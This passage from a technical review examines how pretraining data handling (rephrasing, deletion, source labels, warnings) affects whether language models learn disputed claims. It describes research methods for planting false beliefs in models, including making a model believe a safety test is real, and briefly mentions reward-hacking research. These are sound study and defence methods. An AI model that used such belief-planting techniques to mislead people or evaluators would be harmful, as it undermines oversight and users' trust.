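Summaries often have this problem. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These models are now old, but the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the earlier ones, so the problem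 may not have gone away.

According to Hojel and colleagues, LLaMA 3.3 70B was also used to rewrite mathematics pages for a pretraining collection called MegaMath Web Pro. A model they trained on that collection scored 41.4% on a set of mathematics questions, compared with 32.3% for a model trained on the best collection without rewriting. Better selection of pages may explain part of the gain. Idahl and colleagues cite another project, BeyondWeb, which reported that rephrasing made training 7.7 times faster.

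Results like these explain why developers rephrase text, but test scores and training speed don't measure whether the hedges survived. The summarizing results don't settle this either, because a summary, unlike a rephrased document, has to leave things out, and mathematics contains few hedges or attributed claims. A developer who wants to use a rephrased corpus of medical or news text should check its documentation for a direct comparison with the originals, and make one if there is none.

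In the drug example, if rephrasing removed the attribution from half of the 200 documents that have one, the number of documents asserting the claim would rise from 700 to 800 out of 1,000.

### The case for keeping false claims

Suppose the larger trial finds that the drug has no effect, and a developer deletes every document that mentions the claim, including those that cover the trial and the objection. If a user then asks, "Didn't the maker show that this drug halves deaths?", the model may answer that it doesn't know, or it may answer as if the claim were true. A model trained on documents about the dispute could explain what the maker said and why it was wrong.

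The deleted documents would also include the best rebuttals, since a fact-checker usually has to repeat a false claim to correct it. Removal is rarely complete, and if the filter misses ten press releases that make the claim but removes every fact check, the model learns the claim without the correction.

There is some indirect evidence that a model needs to see bad text to recognize it. Longpre and colleagues, cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier, found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxic text. The same may not be true of false claims, because toxic language has recognizable words and patterns, while a sentence like "The drug halved deaths" looks the same whether it is true or false.

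One reply is that the model can get the claim and the evidence from a search engine when someone asks. This works for well-documented disputes if the product has search, but the model still has to judge what it finds. *The SMeL Test* (2025) measures this skill with three tasks. In the first, the model gets a factual question and an untrustworthy source that answers it, and should ignore the source. In the second, it has to choose between two sources of very different quality that slightly contradict each other. In the third, it writes a summary from several sources and loses marks if the untrustworthy ones influence the summary.

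A developer could train two small models, one with the disputed documents and one without, and compare their scores on these tasks. A lower score for the second model would suggest that removing the documents had harmed its judgement of sources in general, but it wouldn't show whether the model could rebut a particular claim about a drug.

The evidence that models learn a claim through repetition is more direct than the evidence that they need to see false claims. This favours reducing repetition of false claims and keeping discussion of them, rather than keeping or deleting everything. Removing whole documents makes most sense when they contain little besides the repeated claim, such as machine-generated pages that repeat a refuted cure to attract clicks.

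### Choosing a treatment

A developer could work through each disputed or refuted claim in this order:

1. Find every document on the claim, whatever its wording, and count how many assert, attribute and deny it.
2. Merge the copies of each text, and keep all their addresses and dates.
3. Keep documents that attribute or deny the claim.
4. If a document asserts the claim and its source is known, put the attribution inside the sentence. Add dated counter-evidence if there is any.
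5. If the source is unknown, cut the claim if the rest still makes sense without it. Otherwise, label the document or remove it.
6. Count again. If the share that assert the claim has gone up, find out why before training.

As with claim records, doing this for every claim would cost too much, so the developer should start with subjects like medicine. Plain assertions of established claims can stay as they are.

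People should also read samples from before and after the change:

| Sample | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Removed documents | How many attribute or deny a disputed claim, and which subjects, publishers and people they cover |
| Kept documents | How many still assert a disputed claim |
| Originals next to their rewritten versions | Whether the source, hedge, date and group studied are still there |
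| All documents on about 50 chosen claims | How the shares that assert, attribute and deny each claim have changed |

For the rewritten versions, annotators should sample only sentences that originally had a hedge or attribution. Most sentences have neither, so a sample of all sentences would make the rewriting look safer than it is. If annotators compare 400 hedged or attributed sentences with their rewrites and find that 20 have lost a hedge or attribution, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%. If they check 300 and find no losses, the rate is probably below 1%, but a million such sentences could still include up to 10,000 that now claim more than their authors did.

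## Training with source and reliability labels

A developer can also leave "The drug halved deaths" unedited and put a source label in front of the document, in the hope that a model will learn less from the drug maker's press release than from the regulator's review. Some researchers have labelled whole pretraining corpora and measured whether models learned faster. Others have finetuned models on small artificial datasets and measured whether a label changed which claims the models treated as true.

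### Web addresses before each document

*Metadata conditioning* means training a model on documents preceded by information about them. Gao and colleagues call their version MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". Every document begins with its source website's domain for the first 90% of training, and the domains are left out for the last 10%, the cooldown.

Because Gao and colleagues mask the address, the loss for a document of K tokens from domain c is

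$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(x_k \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})$$

This loss differs from the ordinary next-token loss only because the model can use c in every prediction. This could matter a lot for disputed claims. In the earlier example, where 70 press releases say the drug halved deaths and 30 reviews by the regulator say it made no difference, the model can tell the two kinds of document apart by their domain, without having to recognise a press release by its style.

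The cooldown is used because people rarely type a web address before a question. On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 50.3% without the cooldown and 56.7% with it, compared with 55.7% for a model trained in the ordinary way. But the cooldown could weaken whatever the model learned from the addresses about a dispute, because once the addresses are gone, the loss again rewards the model for giving "halved deaths" a probability of 0.7. Gao and colleagues did not test for this.

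The main benefit is faster training. The MeCo model trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The method also helped at three other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once. Repeating the last tenth of the ordinary model's training on different data changed its average score by about 0.1 points, but full repeats might vary more.

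To find out what the addresses contribute, the team tried other labels in their place:

| Label before each document | Example | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7 |
| Ending of the domain | "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain, for the most common 0.2% of sites only | Wikipedia's domain, or "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Domain (MeCo) | Wikipedia's domain | 56.7 |
| Domain replaced by a random string | "7dsjuj3a-olp0" | 56.7 |
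| Full address | The address of Wikipedia's article on Bill Gates | 56.8 |
| Topic written by a language model | "Technology leader biography" | 56.6 |

The most informative test used random strings as labels. Every document from one site got the same string, so the model could identify which documents belonged together but couldn't use learned associations with the word "Wikipedia". It did just as well as with site names, which suggests that the labels help mainly by grouping documents by source.

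Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn which groups are useful and give them more weight, or it may better organise what it learns without learning which groups are useful. The random strings don't show which explanation is right, because a model could learn that one string usually comes before accurate text.

Real addresses do have an advantage when someone uses the model. The MeCo model answered 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site came before each question, compared with 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 54.7% with no address. Invented addresses containing words like "fact" and "quiz" also helped, so the model was responding to how an address looks, even when no such site exists. A drug company that registered a domain with "medicalfacts" in its name might benefit in the same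 way.

### Do quality scores help?

Two later studies led by Dongyang Fan seem to give conflicting evidence on whether labels that rate a document work better than labels that only identify its source.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They labeled 90% of the text and left the label empty for the other 10%, mixing the two throughout training instead of using a cooldown. Full web addresses as labels raised the average score on nine tests from 46.7% to 47.8%, and the model trained with them needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary one. Quality scores as labels didn't help, with an average of 46.6%.

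Even the addresses helped only when each test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the average score was 46.9% with addresses and 46.7% with ordinary training. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model needs a longer prompt to infer what kind of document it is continuing. They also failed to reproduce MeCo's improvement, as their own MeCo model scored 46.7%, the same as ordinary training, though they used different data, a different model and different test software. MeCo therefore may not save a developer with a new corpus a third of the data.

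Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, kept the same set-up but made the quality scores more precise. The scores come from a program that rates educational value from 0 to 5, and FineWeb-Edu keeps only documents that round to 3 or more. Rounded scores therefore give just three different labels. Multiplying the unrounded score by ten and dropping the rest gives labels from 25 to 50. These are the averages with five worked examples:

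| Label before each document | Number of possible labels | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 |
| Full web address | Unlimited | 47.7 |
| Rounded quality score | 3 | 46.6 |
| Precise quality score | 26 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in a language model's own words | Unlimited | 47.3 |
| The same five meaningless tokens every time | 1 | 47.1 |

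The earlier study had tested only rounded scores, so the two results are compatible. Quality scores can help if they are precise enough.

Fan and colleagues conclude that finer labels work better, but the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because 26 quality scores helped and 576 combinations of topic and format didn't. In the last row, five meaningless tokens, identical for every document, improved the result by 0.4 points, compared with 0.6 for precise quality scores. The model may have used these tokens to store its own estimate of quality, since its attention to them differed between good and bad documents. If so, the model may be able to work out from the text much of the information that a quality score adds.

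Like the quality filters described earlier, these scores also can't show whether the drug works.

None of these three studies measured whether labels made a model less likely to believe a disputed claim. They measured training speed, test scores, harmful language and what other programs could read from the models' internal states. The closest they came was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, which Gao and colleagues included among their ten tests:

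| Model size | Ordinary training (%) | MeCo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The TruthfulQA scores show no consistent pattern, and a higher score doesn't always mean a better model. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1% after a tenth of its training and 35.2% at the end. The version of MeCo without a cooldown scored 41.0%, even though it had the worst average of all. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same disputed claims, one with web addresses and one without, and compare how often each model states the claims as fact.

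### How a model learns which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, measured what a model treats as true, using artificial data. They gave 4,000 famous people random aliases. Each *definition* began with a *tag*, a random six-character string that stood for a source, and then linked an alias to a name, as in "xyz Cleopatra". One tag always came with correct definitions and another with incorrect ones. The tags meant nothing to the model beforehand, so any difference in how it treated them had to come from the training.

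The training had two stages:

1. Pythia 2.8B, a public model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on definitions and on separate questions and answers about the same aliases. If the reliable tag came before "xyz Cleopatra", the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". If the unreliable tag came before "abc Socrates", the answers about abc didn't fit Socrates. They might say that abc lived in the UK.
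2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. Some had the reliable tag, some the unreliable tag and some a tag the model had never seen. All of these definitions were correct by the standard of the final test, whatever their tag.

The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases, such as when the person was born and what they did. The main groups were:

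| Stage | Tag | Definitions | Questions and answers in training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | Correct | Yes | 1,000 |
| 1 | Unreliable | Incorrect | Yes | 1,000 |
| 2 | Reliable | Correct | No | 320 |
| 2 | Unreliable | Correct | No | 320 |
| 2 | New | Correct | No | 320 |

The model answered more questions correctly about the new aliases when their definitions had the reliable tag. The second stage of training didn't directly reward this difference, because it included no questions and treating the tags differently didn't lower the loss. The loss on the definitions was practically the same for both tags. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from later text, an effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues call *implicit meta-learning*.

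They repeated the experiment 20 times with new aliases, tags and groups, and described the differences as "small but significant". The gap between the tags was wider when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, although it got fewer of those questions right overall.

The result is encouraging for the drug example. If the regulator's reviews usually agree with the rest of the corpus and the company's press releases usually don't, a model that sees their labels might learn less from the company's next press release, even if no other document mentions its claim.

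Real sources are rarely always right or always wrong, so the researchers also varied how well the tags predicted correct definitions. The model made no distinction between the tags when they predicted nothing, but the difference grew as they became more reliable. When each tag was accurate 95% of the time, the model learned more from the reliable tag's few incorrect definitions than from the unreliable tag's few correct ones, even though it had also trained on questions and answers that contradicted those incorrect definitions. Similarly, a model could learn more from a respected journal's one bad trial than from a good trial on a poor website.

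### Where the effect appears and what may cause it

The effect was stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, probably because a model can't detect a wrong definition unless it has learned facts about the person, such as where Socrates lived.

Word order also mattered, and the tag worked best when it came before the information it qualified. The usual order was tag, alias, name. When the name came before the alias, the model did very badly at giving the name, regardless of the tag. This fits the earlier finding that finetuned models often can't reverse a statement they have learned. When the order was alias, name, tag, the tag again had no effect on direct questions about names, and it had a weaker effect on the ordinary questions.

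Unexpectedly, when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They don't know why. When they trained on everything in a single stage, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. The first stage may have mostly taught the model to learn less from text with the unreliable tag, rather than more from text with the reliable one. If so, a developer who labels only known sources might find that the model learns as much from a website with an unfamiliar label as from the regulator, or more.

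The same team repeated the experiment in several other settings:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models | Effect present |
| Questions about films, books and other works, with Pythia 2.8B | Effect present, but smaller on ordinary questions |
| The same questions with GPT-Neo | Effect only in the largest model |
| A tiny language model trained from scratch on lists of numbers | Weak but statistically very clear |
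| An image model trained on grids of handwritten digits | Effect present, given at least 50 aliases |
| T5-3B, a model with a different design | Unclear |

The tiny model and the image model show that the effect doesn't depend on knowledge from pretraining. But in the number task, definitions stopped making a difference once the training data included enough questions about each alias. Labels may therefore matter most for claims that appear in few other documents, such as the result of a new drug trial.

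The researchers tested two explanations. One concerns *gradients*. The gradient for a piece of text is the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. If a definition and the matching answers have similar gradients, learning the definition also improves the answers. The team measured this as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\left(\nabla D_i, \nabla Q_{i,j}\right)$$

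where $D_i$ is the definition of alias i, $Q_{i,j}$ is one of the k questions about it with its answer, and ∇ is the gradient. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After the first stage, the average was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag, before the model had trained on any of them. A different measure, the distance between the gradients, showed no such pattern. The effect also shrank when each training step used more examples, as the explanation predicts, but so did performance in general. It remains unclear what makes the gradients line up.

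The other explanation is that the model stores definitions from the two tags differently and retrieves the reliable ones more often when it answers. To test this, the team trained a simple program to predict an alias's tag from the model's internal activity. With the usual word order, the program did no better than guessing. So the tag probably had its effect while the model was learning, rather than when it answered. A model like this couldn't warn a user that its answer came from an unreliable source, because its internal state didn't seem to record the source.

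These results depend on what "reliable" meant in the experiment, which was that a tag's definitions agreed with the other training data. A press release repeated by forty websites also agrees with much of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to treat widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings as reliable in the same way. Their data were also artificial, and they leave testing on the kind of text that real language models train on to future work.

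### A tag that makes a model accept a claim

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a tag for nearly the opposite purpose. Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour sometimes want a model to believe something false, such as that a test is real. They usually do this with *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains the model further on machine-written documents that all present a chosen claim as true. Because this method needs a new round of training for each set of claims, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would accept any claim placed in a tag.

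Researchers had a language model write 10,280 false claims on 31 subjects. For each claim they used, they had other models write up to about 500 documents that treated it as true. During training, they put each document after a tag containing its claim and masked the tag. They then gave the trained model a tag containing a claim it had never seen and asked it questions about the claim's subject.

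Their *belief rate* is the share of answers that rely on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. For example, one tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked the company's age, the model wrote that it remembered this date and calculated that Apple was 28 years old in 2023.

On simple questions about unseen claims, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after 10,000. The paper's appendix gives a rate of about 0.54 for 100 claims, counting only answers that don't cite the tag, so the 0.65 may include some answers that do.

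The training data included some documents about true claims. If every tagged claim had been false, the model could have learned that the tag marks falsehoods, which would have defeated the purpose. With true claims included, the tag didn't indicate whether a claim was true, and the model learned to go along with whatever was inside.

Sutradhar and Roger's model learned to respond to a tag, not to judge reliability. It was trained with a single tag, which gave it no basis for comparing sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model, by contrast, was trained on evidence that one tag was more reliable than the other.

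The model's internal activity also supports this reading. They translated the activity at the end of the tag into likely words and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, the average count was 0.53 for false claims and 0.01 for true ones. After training, it was about 0.01 for both. The training seems to have removed the distinction between true and false claims inside the tag, though the absence of such words doesn't prove that the model believed the claims.

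When a user twice told the trained model that it was wrong, it held on to the false claim in only 47% of conversations. With a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the share of answers that acted on the claim rose to about 90%, but no more than 20% of answers did so without citing the prompt, so the larger model was mostly following the tag openly.

The experiment shows that a label can change how a model treats claims it has never trained on. Perhaps a developer could use the same method to teach a model that what follows a label is only a company's claim. Sutradhar and Roger didn't try this, and it may be harder, because their documents all demonstrated the behaviour they wanted, while ordinary press releases don't demonstrate how to doubt their claims.

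### Choosing how to label

The first decision is how narrow each label should be. A newspaper's domain is too broad a label because it covers both the newspaper's own investigations and the press releases it reprints, so it can't separate a drug maker's claim from the newspaper's reporting. A label such as "press release, drug maker", taken from the claim record, would be better. But a label that is too narrow covers too few documents for a model to learn how reliable the source is. In Gao and colleagues' corpus, about a third of the text came from sites with fewer than roughly 100 documents each.

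Using one label for the site and another for the type of source may not solve this, since the evidence on combining labels isn't encouraging. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's model scored 46.1% with both a web address and a rounded quality score, lower than with either alone. In *Beyond URLs*, combining the web address with precise quality scores sped up early training, but the final results were about the same as with ordinary training. A single label that combines the important information may be safer, though none of these studies tested one for disputed claims.

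A language model reads from left to right, so a label can affect how it processes a document only if the label comes first. If the label comes last and the developer doesn't mask it, the model has to predict it from the document. Predicting the label can also help training, but with a different kind of label. In *Beyond URLs*, rounded quality scores at the end raised the average from 46.7% to 47.1%, while precise scores there raised it only to 46.8%. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model used too much capacity predicting the exact score. When they split a long document, they repeated the label for every piece, which a developer should also do if the label contains a warning about the source.

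It may be worth putting the label inside the sentence as well. The program that had failed to find the tag in the model's internal activity could find it when Krasheninnikov and colleagues' definitions placed the tag after the alias and before the name. An attribution in the same position would read "The drug, the maker said, halved deaths". The experiment used random strings, so this is only a hint that such wording could help a model remember who made a claim.

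Masking makes sense for a label that comes before the text, because the developer wants the model to use the label, not write one. But a model meant to cite its sources has to learn to produce the identifiers, so the developer can't mask them everywhere.

A model trained with masking may also repeat a claim when there is no label, because it still trains on every word of the document. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on documents alone, the belief rate was 0.56 even with no tag in the prompt. It rose as high as 0.77 when they increased the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They reduced the problem by adding ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag on an unrelated subject, each paired with the original model's answer. These examples were part of the 5.6% of their final training data that wasn't documents.

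A wide variety of labelled claims seems to help more than many documents about each claim. Sutradhar and Roger trained one set of models on 40 false claims and increased the number of documents per claim:

| Documents per claim | Belief rate on unseen claims |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.32 |

In the separate test with 100 documents per claim, training on 100 claims gave a belief rate of at least about 0.54. This is much higher than the rate in the last row of the table and took half as many documents, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of unseen claims. The rate rose to 0.86 with 10,000 claims, but that also involved 100 times as much training, so greater variety may not explain the whole rise. For source labels, this suggests covering many subjects and many kinds of claim, because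 a model trained with the "drug maker" label only on heart drugs may not apply what it learned to vaccines.

The hardest problem is how the model behaves without a label, since users who ask about the drug won't type the maker's domain first. A cooldown or a share of unlabelled text keeps the model working normally. In Gao and colleagues' tests, leaving 10% of the text unlabelled throughout gave an average of 56.4%, close to the 56.7% with a cooldown. But these averages don't measure whether the model still treats the maker's claim with caution. A developer should therefore ask the finished model about the drug with the maker's label, the regulator's label, an unfamiliar label and no label, and give the most weight to the answers it gives without a label.

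## When the model learns the claim and ignores the warning

A developer could put a warning before the press release, such as "The claims in this document are false", instead of a label that identifies the source. A person who read the warning first would doubt everything after it, but language models trained on such documents have mostly learned the claims anyway.

The evidence comes from synthetic document finetuning, which researchers normally use to teach a model a false claim by training it on machine-written documents. If they add warnings to those documents, they can measure how much the warnings weaken the effect.

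### How researchers plant a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a public model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had already finetuned to answer users. For each claim they followed four steps:

1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
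2. A language model listed types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then planned, wrote and revised documents of each type.
3. The team mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put the same short tag before every machine-written document and masked it. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
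4. They trained a low-rank adapter on the mixture with a pretraining-style loss.

The documents averaged about 500 tokens. Writing 40,000 of them cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one.

The claims fell into four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
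| Before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports that contradict it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

A claim about a new drug would usually belong to one of the first three classes, since basic science rarely rules it out.

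The team also varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Models typically began to treat a claim as true between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), and egregious claims needed the most. For the more plausible claims, training repeatedly on a much smaller set of documents worked about as well as training on 40,000 different ones.

It mattered more that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with each other than that they looked genuine, which made little difference. The original Llama model rated most of them as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers.

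Teaching a model a claim doesn't always change its behaviour as researchers hope. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a task) as compatible with good behaviour. The training did not prevent the broader misbehaviour that a model can learn from reward hacking.

### Warnings that changed little

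Slocum and colleagues then added warnings to the training text. The shortest told the model that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts of it were false. These were the results:

| Addition to the training text | Effect on belief in the claim |
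|---|---|
| Short warning before each document | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Long warning that identifies the false parts | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Statement that the document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Warning inside training chats, before the user's message or the reply | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Instruction, before a document, to pretend that the claim is true | Prevented for egregious claims, and lower on some tests for others |
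| The same instruction before a chat | Prevented in every class |

The model interpreted the warnings correctly. When the researchers asked it directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it cited the disclaimer and identified them as false.

The instruction to pretend was the exception. When the researchers removed it before testing, the model answered truthfully. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation may be that a model that already follows instructions would give the false replies in these chats with little or no training, so the training had little to change. A warning, by contrast, doesn't explain why a document would go on asserting the claim.

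Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, measured the same failure in Qwen3-8B. Penman uses Mayne and colleagues' (2026) name for it, *Negation Neglect*, and credits Slocum and colleagues with observing it first. The notices came before and after each document and were hard to misread. One included the sentence "The scenario presented is wholly imaginary from beginning to end".

There were four test scenarios:

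- *Sheeran*: about 10,000 documents in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics
- *Dentist*: about 10,000 documents about an invented dentist in Portland
- *Novelists*: 24 invented novelists, with six short texts about each
- *Mixed*: 50 invented people, places and other things from 50 fields, also with a few short texts each

Penman counted an answer as *resisted* if it was coherent and treated the content as false. An answer that made up opening hours for the dentist's practice didn't count, because it implied that the dentist existed.

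Models resisted in about 9% of answers on average with the notices and 15% without them. The gap comes entirely from *Dentist*, where repeated runs without notices varied widely, so it doesn't mean the notices did harm. The notices made no difference in *Sheeran* and *Novelists*, and in *Mixed* they raised the share from 7% to 12%.

### Changing the training step instead of the text

Penman's remedy leaves the notices out and changes what the model learns from each document. In ordinary finetuning, each step changes the weights according to a gradient *g*. Penman trained a set of small networks, which he calls Goggles, to add a correction *r*:

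$$g_{\text{new}} = g + r$$

Preparing and using them takes six steps:

1. *Write documents and questions.* Language models wrote about 40,000 documents on about 4,000 subjects, with about ten questions for each subject. Every document contained a false claim about something real or described something invented. Penman added four more of Mayne and colleagues' scenarios and kept *Sheeran* and *Dentist* for testing.
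2. *Record a teacher's answers.* The teacher is Qwen3-8B itself, with a prompt that contains a passage, the information that it is fictional and the corresponding real fact. The teacher answers as if from memory and mentions that the content is fictional. Penman saved the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens.
3. *Train a student.* A new adapter trains on the documents without any notice, while Goggles corrects its gradients.
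4. *Compare the student with the teacher.* The student gets the same questions, with neither the document nor the notice in its prompt.
5. *Adjust Goggles* to make the student's answers more like the teacher's, and repeat with other subjects.
6. *Freeze Goggles and use it on new documents.* This step needs no teacher and no questions. The developer then removes Goggles and keeps an ordinary adapter.

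The comparison in step 4 uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for each position in the answer is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{w} p_{\text{student}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(w)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}$$

where *w* runs over the possible next tokens. The result is zero if student and teacher agree exactly. Suppose the next word can only be "fictional" or "real". If the teacher gives "fictional" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1, the divergence is 1.76 (with natural logarithms). Penman added the same measure for unrelated questions, with the original model's answers as the target. Otherwise Goggles could have succeeded by making the student call everything fictional.

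The table shows the share of resisted answers in percent, with a plain average of the four scenarios:

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without notices | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Documents with notices | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| In-context distillation | 95 | 100 | – | – | – |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 | 88 |
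| Goggles, "planted by Redwood Research" | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 | 95 |

According to Penman's abstract, models trained through Goggles flag the content as fictional "roughly 91%" of the time. This figure seems to pool the last two rows, which together average 92%. The "fictional" version alone reached 88%. Penman's appendix gives 90% for *Sheeran* where the main table has 94%, and using the lower number brings the pooled average to 91%.

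*In-context distillation* is a simpler method that did at least as well as the "fictional" version. It trains the model on the documents while also training it to match a teacher that has seen the notice. But every subject needs its own questions and teacher's answers. Penman estimated that the 74 subjects in *Novelists* and *Mixed* would need about 1,000 questions, and didn't run the method on them. A developer worried about one disputed drug could write the questions in an afternoon and wouldn't need Goggles.

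The last row is the most relevant to attribution. The teacher's prompt for this row included the information that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as a test. Models trained this way named Redwood in 79% of their resisting answers about the dentist and 10% of those about Sheeran, and never in answers to neutral questions. So training can teach a model where a text came from as well as whether to believe it. But each version of Goggles carries one fixed message, and an attribution such as "the maker says this, and the regulator disputes it" would need a different message for every claim.

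Both versions also treat the content as false, which would be wrong for a claim that is only disputed. Someone still has to label the documents that should be trained through Goggles.

The results come from a preprint by one author, who tested one 8-billion-parameter model and trained only low-rank adapters. Each version of Goggles took about 190 GPU-hours to prepare. The published error ranges cover different orderings of the documents with the same Goggles, so they don't show how much results would vary if Goggles were retrained. Qwen3-8B itself judged the answers for *Novelists* and *Mixed*, while GPT-5.5 judged the others.

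Penman also warns that the message doesn't take hold if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train Goggles. But the long *Sheeran* and *Dentist* runs worked at a tenth of the learning rate used in the 20-step tests, so the number of steps may matter too.

### Why the warning gets lost

Penman suggests that the notice may be too short compared with the document. A 20-token warning makes up only 4% of a 500-token document, and the loss adds up over all the tokens the model has to predict. But in Slocum and colleagues' tests, neither the longer warnings nor the more conspicuous one did better than the short one. Length alone therefore seems an unlikely explanation, though all these warnings came before or after the false text, and a warning inside every sentence might work differently.

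The loss itself suggests a better explanation. Suppose every document that says the drug "halved deaths" begins with a warning, and compare two models that could result from training on them:

| | Probability of "halved deaths" after a warning | Probability without a warning | Loss on each document that has a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 bits |

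Model B has learned what the developer wanted, but its loss is no lower than Model A's. The warning doesn't help predict the claim, because every document about the drug makes it. Suppose the corpus also contains documents without a warning that say the drug "made no difference". If that phrase and the claim are the only possible continuations, each such document adds 3.3 bits to Model A's loss and 0.15 to Model B's. Training favours Model B only when the corpus includes such documents. The ordinary web pages in Slocum and colleagues' mixture probably said little about the planted claims, so they would have provided almost no training signal for telling the two cases apart.

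This argument doesn't explain why training ends up with Model A when both models fit equally well. Penman, citing Mayne and colleagues, attributes this to a bias towards representing claims as true. On this account, a model can reach a state consistent with the notice, but further finetuning moves it away. Across plausibility classes, warnings helped only where the model had strong knowledge contradicting the claim, which fits such a bias. Slocum and colleagues also found that the probability a model gave to the false version before training was a good predictor of how well training would implant the claim.

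But calling the failure a "bias" mostly names it without identifying what in the model or its earlier training causes it. The bias must also be avoidable, because the chats with an instruction to pretend contained the same false claims, and the model didn't carry them over into its ordinary answers.

Another possibility is that models have had too little practice with such notices. They understand the words, but may never have been trained to learn less from the text that follows. Training a model on an explanation of the problem doesn't seem to be enough. Before planting a claim, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explains synthetic document finetuning, and the model still came to treat the claim as true.

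Training a model to heed warnings might help more, since Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept new claims placed in a tag. Nobody in these studies tried the same training with a tag that means "doubt this".

Models can have trouble with such notices even in a prompt, although Penman writes that they have "no trouble" with them there. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a prediction from a source that the prompt described as right 0% of the time. On average they moved towards the source's answer, when they should have moved away from it. Part of the weakness therefore exists before any training on the documents.

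### Why source labels sometimes work

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, the model learned more from definitions with a reliable tag than from those with an unreliable one. This seems to contradict the results above, but the training data differed. In their first stage, questions and answers contradicted 1,000 definitions with the unreliable tag, so a model that ignored the tag would have made worse predictions. Slocum and colleagues' warnings came with no such evidence.

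In-context distillation and Goggles fit the same explanation. Both use a teacher's answers to show the model how to respond to the content later, which ordinary training on a document with a warning does not do.

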